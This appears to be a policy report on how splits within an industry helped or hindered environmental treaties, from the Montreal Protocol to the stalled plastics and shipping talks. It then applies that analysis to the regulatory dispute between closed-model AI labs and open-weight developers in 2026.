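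Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone version of this alliance "the green and the greedy". Before 1987 the alliance was loose. The environmental group that sued the EPA faced the CFC industry in court, and the two sides wanted very different timetables. They agreed only on the need for an international limit, but their shared support could help American negotiators without either side having to trust the other.

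Companies and environmental groups worked together more closely after the signing. Food-packaging companies agreed with environmental groups to stop using CFCs in packaging, and an industry spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the talks had been very amiable. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and helped market them. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market, taking market share from the substitutes sold by chemical companies.

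Those companies promoted HCFCs, which are closely related to CFCs but do less damage to ozone. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them. Environmental groups wanted an early phase-out, but in 1992, after strong lobbying mainly by American chemical, refrigeration and air conditioning companies, governments set a phase-out date of 2020 and allowed HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. So the companies that helped campaigners get rid of CFCs also helped keep HCFCs on the market for decades.

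### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to American senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Greenpeace quotes the letter in *Du Pont*, a hostile report on the company. On March 15, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. The panel's only member from industry was Mac McFarland, a DuPont scientist. McFarland and Steed recommended that the company all but eliminate production, and senior managers accepted within a week. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

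Falkner argues that corporate decisions, especially this one, did more than any political or scientific development to make a complete ban a realistic subject for negotiation. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and later set itself a 1995 deadline. It asked the German government to seek the same rules across Europe, much as DuPont had sought an international treaty in 1986. Germany proposed a 1995 deadline to the European Community, but France, Britain and Spain objected. The Community settled on 2000, and President George H. W. Bush announced the same date for the United States the next day.

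The companies that used CFCs divided too, and they did so mainly according to how easily they could manage without them.

- **Aerosols.** European spray makers first expected to switch to HCFCs. A few companies chose hydrocarbons instead and advertised their products as ozone friendly, and the rest soon followed. Hydrocarbons also turned out to be cheaper than HCFCs.
- **Electronics.** Manufacturers had long called the solvent CFC-113 essential. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a natural product that could clean circuit boards, and other companies found ways to skip the cleaning altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.
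- **Cooling.** Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose until 1990. American carmakers later warned that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for servicing, and the government asked DuPont to extend production by a year.

Progress in aerosols and electronics gave governments proof from companies that used CFCs, as well as those that made them, that a ban was practical. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline for most CFCs up to 1996. According to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group that collects failed industry predictions, DuPont had testified in January 1990 that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". But by 1991 its executives were urging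 the EPA to speed up the phaseout.

Conflict between businesses probably contributed more to the 1990 tightening than to the original treaty. In 1987 governments imposed a cut that the producers opposed. By 1990 the largest producers in the United States and Germany had committed to a phase-out before the treaty required one, and negotiators were mostly arguing about dates.

### Profit or the threat of regulation

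Scholars disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit. CFCs had become a poor business after the spray can ban left American factories with too much capacity, and prices had barely kept up with inflation for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and they were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist whose argument appears in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), adds that DuPont patented a process for making one leading substitute in 1980.

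Parson agrees that chemists had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s. But he says the breakthroughs that proved them viable came only from 1988 onward, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. He also says companies did the work because they feared regulation. He traces the story of DuPont's secret breakthrough to a 1993 journal article that relied on interviews with ICI executives. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article, although the later one with Briscoe credits DuPont with only limited progress on substitutes by 1986.

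The dates help to separate the two explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | The threat of wider American rules recedes, and DuPont stops its research on substitutes |
| Spring 1985 | British scientists discover the ozone hole |
| May 1986 | A court sets deadlines for the EPA to decide on CFC rules |
| June 1986 | DuPont's scientists begin a review of the evidence |
| August–September 1986 | The Alliance and then DuPont endorse international limits |
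| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | DuPont's chairman rejects dramatic cuts, the Ozone Trends Panel reports, and DuPont announces a phase-out |

The timing of DuPont's research depended on the prospect of regulation as well as on profit. DuPont knew about the substitutes and the weak CFC market in 1980, but it set aside its research for about six years because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. A market for substitutes would exist only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont revived its program in 1986, once regulation looked likely again.

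According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the European producers had the same long-term interest in substitutes as DuPont, and ICI expected to open its first plant for the leading substitute only months after DuPont. But the European producers faced no court deadline in 1986, and they resisted. The comparison isn't perfect, because they also had a larger aerosol business to lose. Hoechst fits the pattern better, because it later endorsed a phase-out in response to a German parliamentary commission that had called for a 95 percent cut.

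The threat of regulation is harder to separate from the science, because the ozone hole, the court's deadlines and DuPont's internal review came within little more than a year. Parson himself says that the Alliance's first endorsement was a response to scientific evidence of the risk. DuPont's commercial prospects can't have changed much between March 4 and March 24, 1988, but the evidence did, and DuPont's officials knew that the new evidence would soon lead to tighter rules. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

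Most likely, new science and the threat of American rules made DuPont act when it did, and the prospect of profit made a treaty attractive once some regulation seemed certain. This is close to Falkner's view that the chemical companies responded to social and political pressure and then used their control of technology to shape the rules. If so, American regulators and courts helped create the split in industry that later helped American negotiators.

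### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do trap heat. The most common HFC warms the climate 1,430 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to ZNetwork's opinion piece *Lost in the Ozone Again*. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs in stages.

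Some producers again had a replacement to sell. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that DuPont had backed an HFC phase-out years earlier. A DuPont manager explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs, the next generation of coolants. Chemours and Honeywell, the other large American producer of HFOs, both stood to gain if governments restricted the older chemicals.

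A national rule came first here too. In 2015 the EPA moved some HFCs from its list of safe substitutes to its list of prohibited ones. Two manufacturers of the older chemicals, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged the rule in court. Arkema is the successor to Atochem, which had held out longest against the Montreal Protocol. Honeywell and Chemours defended the rule, and so did the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the EPA over CFCs in the 1980s. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in 2017, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

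The chief executive of Chemours met the head of the EPA in May 2017, and The Intercept (2018) reports that the company also wanted help promoting HFOs and holding off more environmentally friendly coolants. As with HCFCs, a producer supported ending the use of the old chemical and tried to make its own product the replacement.

The Kigali Amendment is weaker evidence than the Montreal Protocol that a split in industry helps governments reach agreement. At Kigali, governments were amending a treaty that already had expert panels, regular meetings and a fund to help developing countries comply. They might have reached agreement even with less help from business.

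### Conditions that favored the ozone treaty

The CFC industry split under unusually good conditions for a treaty. Four of them stand out.

- **Few producers.** Five companies in the United States, Germany, Britain and France dominated world production. A change of position by one of them could alter a government's policy. The companies that used CFCs were far more numerous, and too varied to organize a joint defense.
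- **A workable substitute.** Even at several times the price, a new coolant added little to the cost of a refrigerator. The same treaty made slower progress on methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers found harder to replace. What could serve as a substitute for frontier AI is much less obvious.
- **A leading firm in favor.** DuPont was the largest producer, yet CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987. For Hoechst the share was about 0.5 percent. Both could give up the product without endangering the company, which is not true of a firm that sells little else.
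- **A credible threat of national rules.** American producers faced a court timetable and an agency that had already called CFCs dangerous, and they remembered losing sales to Europe after the spray can ban. Of the four conditions, this one probably did the most to start the process, because DuPont had left its substitutes on the shelf for as long as the threat was absent.

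## When a split blocks or weakens an agreement

Few other negotiations have met all four of those conditions. Companies also took opposite sides over climate change, genetically modified crops, plastics and shipping, but governments ended up with a weak agreement, one that a major country never joined, or none at all.

A split can fail to help in three ways.

- **Opponents hold a veto.** The firms that object may have blocking power in a country that the agreement needs. Support from companies elsewhere then makes little difference, since a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.
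- **Governments settle for the minimum.** Negotiators may look for terms that both camps can accept. Each exemption removes an opponent, until the treaty contains only what every important firm will tolerate.
- **Supporters mainly want to burden their rivals.** Some firms favor a rule because it would cost their competitors more. The competitors' governments can see this too, and may refuse a treaty that takes sales away from their own companies.

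### Kyoto and the Global Climate Coalition

BP's American subsidiary left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, which made a disagreement within the oil industry public. In May 1997 John Browne, the head of BP, acknowledged the growing scientific consensus on climate change, called for precautionary action and announced a major investment in solar power. Shell left the coalition in 1998. Ford, DaimlerChrysler, General Motors and Texaco left between December 1999 and February 2000, and the coalition closed in 2002.

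Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on December 11, 1997. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted against a treaty of that kind. President Bush abandoned it in 2001. American business became more divided over these years, yet American policy moved further from the treaty, which suggests that the number of companies on each side did not decide the matter.

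Falkner argues that Bush's position did not reflect the interests of American business as a whole. Oil and coal companies had unusually close ties to the administration, which gave them more influence than other companies. The firms in favor of climate limits were also weaker than they looked. Renewable energy companies were small. Insurers were rich, and the two largest reinsurers, Munich Re and Swiss Re, warned as early as 1992 that climate change could eventually bankrupt their industry. But insurers were inexperienced lobbyists and found it hard to move their own investments out of fossil fuels.

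The Senate objected partly because the Kyoto Protocol set targets only for industrialized countries. A steel mill in Ohio might face new costs that a competing mill in China would not.

After the United States withdrew from Kyoto, other countries gained the power to block it. The treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent. The remaining countries accounted for only 46.5 percent, so Russia could now block the treaty by itself. In 2001 negotiators gave Russia, Japan and Canada generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February.

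The treaty also kept emissions trading and other flexible arrangements that American negotiators had insisted on, so other governments made concessions to the United States without getting its participation.

### The American climate bill of 2009

Companies were much more willing to support climate rules in 2008 than they had been ten years earlier. In the dissertation *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance*, Vormedal (2011) writes that a group of executives surprised President George H. W. Bush in 1992 by offering to help design environmental regulation. By 2008, several business associations accepted limits on emissions, and some were lobbying for them. Vormedal calls this a tipping point, the stage at which enough business lobbies support a new regulation to give it political momentum.

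The best-known group of this kind in Washington was the US Climate Action Partnership. Alcoa, Duke Energy, General Electric, DuPont and other companies founded it with several environmental groups in January 2007. Its proposals shaped the Waxman–Markey bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 219 votes to 212 on June 26, 2009. Although the sponsors had agreed to start by giving away about 85 percent of the emission permits, 44 Democrats voted against the bill.

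In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Every state has two senators, and many states depended on coal, oil or heavy manufacturing. Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010, and BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the Partnership the following month. On July 22, 2010, Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, gave up on a broad climate bill without holding a vote.

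The bill was also hurt by a deep recession and by the fight over health insurance, which had used up much of the Democrats' time and goodwill. So its failure doesn't show that corporate support was worthless. But that support was shallower than it looked from the list of companies, because firms such as Duke were hedging. In the fall of 2009, four companies, including Exelon and Apple, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its stance on climate, but the Chamber continued to oppose the bill. This outcome is consistent with Vormedal's theory, in which a tipping point produces major progress only under favorable conditions.

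The bill's failure also had international effects. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level, in line with the law it expected Congress to pass. Other governments had to judge an offer that depended on winning 60 votes in the Senate.

### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms. Governments adopted it in Montreal on January 29, 2000, a year after negotiations in Cartagena, Colombia, had collapsed. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, all large exporters of farm produce, wanted a narrow treaty, while the European Union and most developing countries wanted a broad one.

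Companies wanted different things from the treaty depending on what they shipped across borders, but they did not split into supporters and opponents. The final rules closely follow the differences in what they wanted.

- **Seed firms**, such as Monsanto, sold living seeds for planting. Many countries already required them to get approval before anyone could grow a new crop, so they could adapt to a treaty that required something similar. The protocol's strictest procedure applies to seeds. An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment, and that country's government then has 270 days to decide.
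- **Grain traders**, such as Cargill and Archer Daniels Midland, mixed the harvests of thousands of farms in the same silos and ships. To identify every modified variety, they would have needed separate storage from the farm to the port. The protocol exempts grain for food, animal feed and processing from the consent procedure. A government that approves a new crop must tell other countries within 15 days through a shared database. Under the original terms, shipping documents needed only to state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.
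- **Drug makers** used modified organisms to produce medicines that health regulators already checked. They had little to gain from a second set of rules, and the protocol leaves out human medicines that other international agreements or organizations cover.

The protocol is therefore strict only where compliance was fairly cheap. Most of the trade falls under its lenient rules, where strict ones would have been expensive to follow. By 2000 more than half of American soybeans were genetically modified, and the United States exported them mainly as grain.

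The exemptions might have other explanations. Governments of grain-exporting countries wanted to protect their farmers and may not have needed traders to persuade them. Medicines posed little threat to wild plants, so few delegates objected to leaving them out. But environmental risk alone does not explain the lenient treatment of grain, because imported corn will grow if a farmer plants it.

The exporting countries also suspected that European governments were protecting their own farmers, who grew almost no modified crops. A strict rule would have cost those farmers very little and might have kept out competing imports. As with Kyoto, the countries that won the largest concessions mostly stayed out of the treaty. The United States could not join because it had never ratified the parent biodiversity convention, and Canada, Australia and Argentina have not joined either. Their exporters still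 have to deal with the protocol when they sell to its members.

### The plastics treaty

In March 2022, governments agreed at the United Nations Environment Assembly to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. They failed to finish it in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. As of early December 2026, negotiators planned to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

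Many companies that sell products in plastic packaging want a plastics treaty. Before the Geneva session, the Business Coalition for a Global Plastics Treaty, which has more than 300 members, including banks and campaign groups, asked delegates for common rules on phasing out the most harmful plastic products, designing products that people can reuse or recycle, and charging companies for the waste they create. After the talks ended without agreement, the coalition expressed regret in *Our statement on the INC-5.2 outcome*, which quotes executives from Unilever, Nestlé and PepsiCo.

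Large consumer brands already pay such charges in many countries. The coalition estimated that common principles would raise $576 billion in charges between 2026 and 2040, compared with $279 billion if each country acted voluntarily. Its members would pay part of that, but so would many competitors that now pay nothing. The coalition openly asks for a level playing field, which would most benefit brands that already pay.

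Petrochemical companies, which make the raw plastic, would lose sales if governments limited production, and they oppose both such limits and global restrictions on the chemicals in plastic. Ross Eisenberg, president of the trade group America's Plastic Makers, said the treaty should end pollution, not "rewrite the rules on chemicals," according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. European producers sounded friendlier to the treaty. Their association, Plastics Europe, said in *Global Plastics Treaty Talks Stall in Geneva* that it was disappointed the talks had failed and called for a global consensus, though seeking consensus also protects the countries that object.

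The split between users and makers of plastic helps negotiators less than it appears to. About 100 countries want to address the growth of plastic production, but the consumer brands' letter to delegates did not ask for a cap on it. Those countries therefore faced organized opposition from producers on the most disputed question in the talks, with much weaker support from the rest of business.

Dawn's *US, world's top producer of plastics, urges countries to reject UN production* (2025) describes a memo, dated July 25, 2025, in which American officials told other governments that they would not accept production targets or global bans on plastic additives. This broadly matched the petrochemical industry's position. A year earlier, the Biden administration had briefly signaled support for limiting production. The companies' interests had barely changed since then, which suggests that a change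 of government can matter more than a split in industry.

The negotiating procedure also protected the objectors. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) explains that negotiators have never agreed on a rule that would let them vote on the treaty when consensus fails. A small group of countries can therefore hold up the text indefinitely.

Negotiators can vote on who leads the talks, as they did in February 2026 after the previous chair resigned. Saudi Arabia insisted on consensus, and Kuwait, Russia and others asked for more time to reach it, but more than 20 countries wanted to vote immediately. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026) reports that Julio Cordano of Chile led the first secret ballot with 73 votes, against 48 and 34 for the other candidates, and won the second by 92 to 53. Argentina asked other countries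 not to treat the vote as a precedent.

By the start of December 2026, Cordano had circulated a new guide for negotiators with wording that would exclude the production of raw plastic, or at least the amount produced, from the treaty. The campaign group Ocean Conservancy called the guide a disgrace, while Eisenberg's association considered it a positive procedural step. Delegates can still change it. If they keep the exclusion, they may get a treaty on waste and product design that both consumer brands and petrochemical producers can accept.

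### The shipping emissions framework

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, set a goal of reaching net zero by around 2050. To meet this goal, governments drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. A ship that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units" at an initial price of $100 or $380 per ton of carbon dioxide, depending on how far over it was. A fund would use the money to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

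On April 11, 2025, governments approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. They met again in October to adopt it, but on October 17 they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, with 21 abstentions. Some countries that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Lloyd's List reported that China, Russia and large oil exporters voted to adjourn, while most EU countries voted to continue.

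Shipowners disagreed about the framework. Their main international association, the International Chamber of Shipping, wanted global rules, partly because the European Union already charges ships for carbon and other regions might follow. A single global charge would be easier to deal with than several regional ones. Some owners had also ordered ships that can run on cleaner fuels, and the framework would have given them an advantage over owners of conventional ships. But shortly before the October vote, a group of large shipowners, including the tanker company Frontline and Saudi Arabia's national carrier Bahri, published a statement of grave concern about the plan.

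Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that Greece and Cyprus, both home to major shipowners, abstained instead of voting with the rest of the EU. Their two votes would not have changed the result, but the abstentions suggest that shipowners' doubts influenced some governments.

American pressure probably mattered more. A week before the vote, members of President Trump's cabinet threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Andrew Forrest, founder of the mining company Fortescue, complained of "intimidatory tactics" and offered to support any country under threat (MarineLink, *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds*, 2025), but his offer was much weaker than the threat of American sanctions.

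Even if supporters had won the two-thirds majority needed for adoption, countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could then have overturned the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of that tonnage. This gives a few small countries considerable blocking power and makes them obvious targets for pressure from larger ones.

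A year later, the framework's supporters still looked fairly strong. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework had come through another round of talks in early September 2026 largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. But at the London meeting that ended on December 4, governments again did not vote on adoption. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, saying that forcing a decision could make later work on the details harder.

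Governments instead approved an outline for a new text, which they plan to negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single limit would replace the current two at first, then split into two at some later date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed that option, and one delegate said nobody really knew how it would work. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with ships starting to comply in 2030.

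Most governments had backed the original design, including the two limits and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The new outline is closer to the minimum the objecting governments might accept, and even that may not win a majority. The International Chamber of Shipping was disappointed that there was no final agreement, because companies are reluctant to spend billions on ships and fuels without knowing the rules.

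### Comparison with ozone

The table sets these cases beside the Montreal Protocol. The last two rows describe the talks as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Was the industry split? | Which side had the larger producers? | Did a major state side with the opponents? | Was there an agreement? | Was it strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, mainly between American and European producers | Supporters, led by DuPont | Britain and France resisted, then signed | Yes | Yes, and governments strengthened it by 1992 |
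| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Yes | Opponents, in the United States | Yes, the United States | Yes, but the United States never ratified | Binding but limited |
| American climate bill, 2009 | Yes | Large companies on both sides | Not a treaty; senators from coal and oil states opposed it | No | No law |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Yes, by type of product | Opponents of broad rules | Yes, the United States and other grain exporters | Yes, but most of those exporters stayed out | For seeds, but not for grain |
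| Plastics treaty | Yes, between users and makers of plastic | Opponents | Yes, the United States and Saudi Arabia | Not yet | The latest text may leave out production |
| Shipping framework | Yes, among shipowners | Large owners on both sides | Yes, the United States and Saudi Arabia | Not yet | The new outline is weaker than the 2025 draft |

Industry was split in every row, so the existence of a split can't explain why the outcomes differ. In every international case except ozone, the United States sided with the opponents. This suggests that the American position may matter, but six well-known cases are too few to measure how often. The larger producers usually sided with the United States, so it is hard to tell whether companies or governments blocked agreements. Shipping is the best case for separating the two, because the industry's main association wanted global rules and the American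 and Saudi governments still delayed them.

In the ozone talks, the United States led the push for a treaty. Britain and France were reluctant but not prepared to hold out alone against the United States and several of their European neighbors.

Even the companies that resisted the ozone treaty could hope to sell substitutes. Fossil fuel companies had none to offer, and makers of raw plastic cannot easily profit when customers use less of it. Grain traders could keep modified crops separate, but they would have needed buyers willing to pay for the extra handling.

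The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined. Kyoto had no such penalty, so an American company could ignore the treaty and keep its foreign customers.

The shipping framework would have been harder to escape. Under IMO practice, countries that adopt a rule can enforce it on any foreign ship that enters their ports, even if the ship's own country has rejected the rule. A ban on trade with outsiders works similarly, and both measures protect firms that comply from competitors that aren't bound by the rule. But opponents who can't avoid a rule by staying out have more reason to stop it before adoption, and in October 2025 the United States sided with the shipping framework's opponents.

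## Closed-model labs and open-weight developers

When governments restricted CFCs, factories stopped making them and the remaining stock gradually ran out. Published model weights would remain available after a similar restriction, because anyone who has a copy can make another. A rule on AI models can therefore be easy to follow for a developer that has kept its weights private and impossible for one that has published them.

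### Control after release

A closed-model lab keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and every customer's request passes through those computers. The lab can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, quickly change the model or switch it off. An open-weight developer has this control only until someone first downloads the weights. After that, other people can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

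A June 2026 episode showed how useful this control can be to a government. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, the US Commerce Department on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30. An open-weight developer that received the same order could have taken down its download page, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

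How much a rule costs each group depends on how much control it demands.

| Rule | Closed-model lab | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about a model's training and risks | Paperwork | Paperwork |
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities before release | A delay; if the model fails, the lab can add safeguards | A delay; if the model fails, it may have to stay unpublished, because users can remove safeguards |
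| Monitor how people use a model | Routine, since requests pass through the lab's computers | Impossible for copies that others run |
| Withdraw a model when a government orders it | Lost sales | Impossible |

The last two rules would usually change little for a closed lab, but an open-weight developer would have to stop publishing weights to comply. Complying would cost closed labs far less than half of what it would cost their rivals, which is the threshold in Kennard's model, so the model predicts that closed labs would lobby for such rules. An open-weight developer could survive by selling access instead, but it would then compete directly with stronger closed models and lose the customers who chose it because they wanted to run the model themselves.

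### Which developers publish weights

By late 2026, few large developers belonged entirely to one group. Meta changed its policy twice within the year. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023, and that they gave it influence over other developers while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as the company's first AI model without open weights.

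Meta now publishes the weights of its weaker models and sells access to its best ones. It began publishing weights again on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) and a license that permits almost any use (Hugging Face, 2026). The same day, Meta promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). On October 12, it introduced its two most capable models and offered them only through its own services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later, it announced Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and a license with some commercial limits (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

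On October 6, Mistral began offering access to Large 4, its largest and most capable model, which has a trillion parameters. It released the weights later that month. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Anthropic's suspension in June had given them reason to worry.

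Nvidia also publishes weights, including those of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model it released in June 2026. It recruited eight AI companies as partners for its next family of models and is building the first base model with Mistral, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*.

Two of the three leading closed labs also publish some weights. OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in August 2025, and Google was already publishing a family of small models called Gemma. Anthropic, the third, keeps all its Claude models closed, so it has no stake in open weights as a developer.

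### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute began when Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American ones. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, briefly ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index, and its low price attracted business customers. Then, on July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. It approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

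Within days, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions. According to reports on July 20, the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could sanction the Chinese developers, whom American officials accused of copying American models.

American companies disagreed about how to respond. On July 23, Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent weeks raising the alarm about cheap Chinese models. One OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the models excellent and said American companies shouldn't be afraid to use them. A startup founder predicted that restrictions would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business.

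On Friday, July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organizations published a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power. It also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that officials should not confuse with theft. The letter does not mention China.

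The first signatures closely matched the companies' business models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observed that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta was a doubtful case because Muse Spark was closed at the time. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leaders that had not signed, would gain the most from a crackdown.

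That pattern lasted about two days. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also signed, and by August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

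Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. The Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent to seek China's cooperation while trying to deny it advanced chips. Governments have often negotiated arms limits with rivals whose technology they were trying to hold back, so the two aims aren't contradictory, though pursuing one may make the other harder.

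On the same Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that plans to develop open tools for defending against cyberattacks. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent at the launch. The longer list of partners in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but still none of those three labs. It also includes SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models and said it planned to publish Grok's weights.

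OpenAI's signature on the letter is weak evidence that it wants more open models. One of its executives had made the "hellscape" remark days earlier, and the Internet Governance Project says OpenAI and Anthropic both raised concerns privately in Washington. OpenAI may have signed to keep its influence with the rest of the industry, much as some oil companies that Drahos studied hid their support for methane rules. It may also have wanted to avoid angering the many software companies that signed, some of which buy its models.

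Google also had a commercial reason to sign, because its cloud business hosts other companies' open models, including Muse Spark Open. Signing committed both companies to very little, because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and does not require signatories to publish anything.

### The EU code of practice

Europe had offered AI companies a more demanding choice a year earlier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove it by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial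 signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while Meta refused to sign. xAI, the developer of Grok and now called SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said the code promoted safety in part but called its copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

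Mistral signed the whole code too. Meta did not, although both companies were known for open models in the summer of 2025, so publishing weights does not decide a company's view of regulation. Meta has since closed its best models, published some weights and closed its best models again, yet in September 2026 it was still not on the Commission's list of signatories. Its objection to the code therefore probably has little to do with whether its models are open.

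Mistral's home market is a more likely explanation for its signature. It sells to European companies and public agencies that have to follow EU law themselves, and a recognized way of complying helps it sell to them. The code also doesn't forbid publishing weights, so Mistral could sign it without giving up its business.

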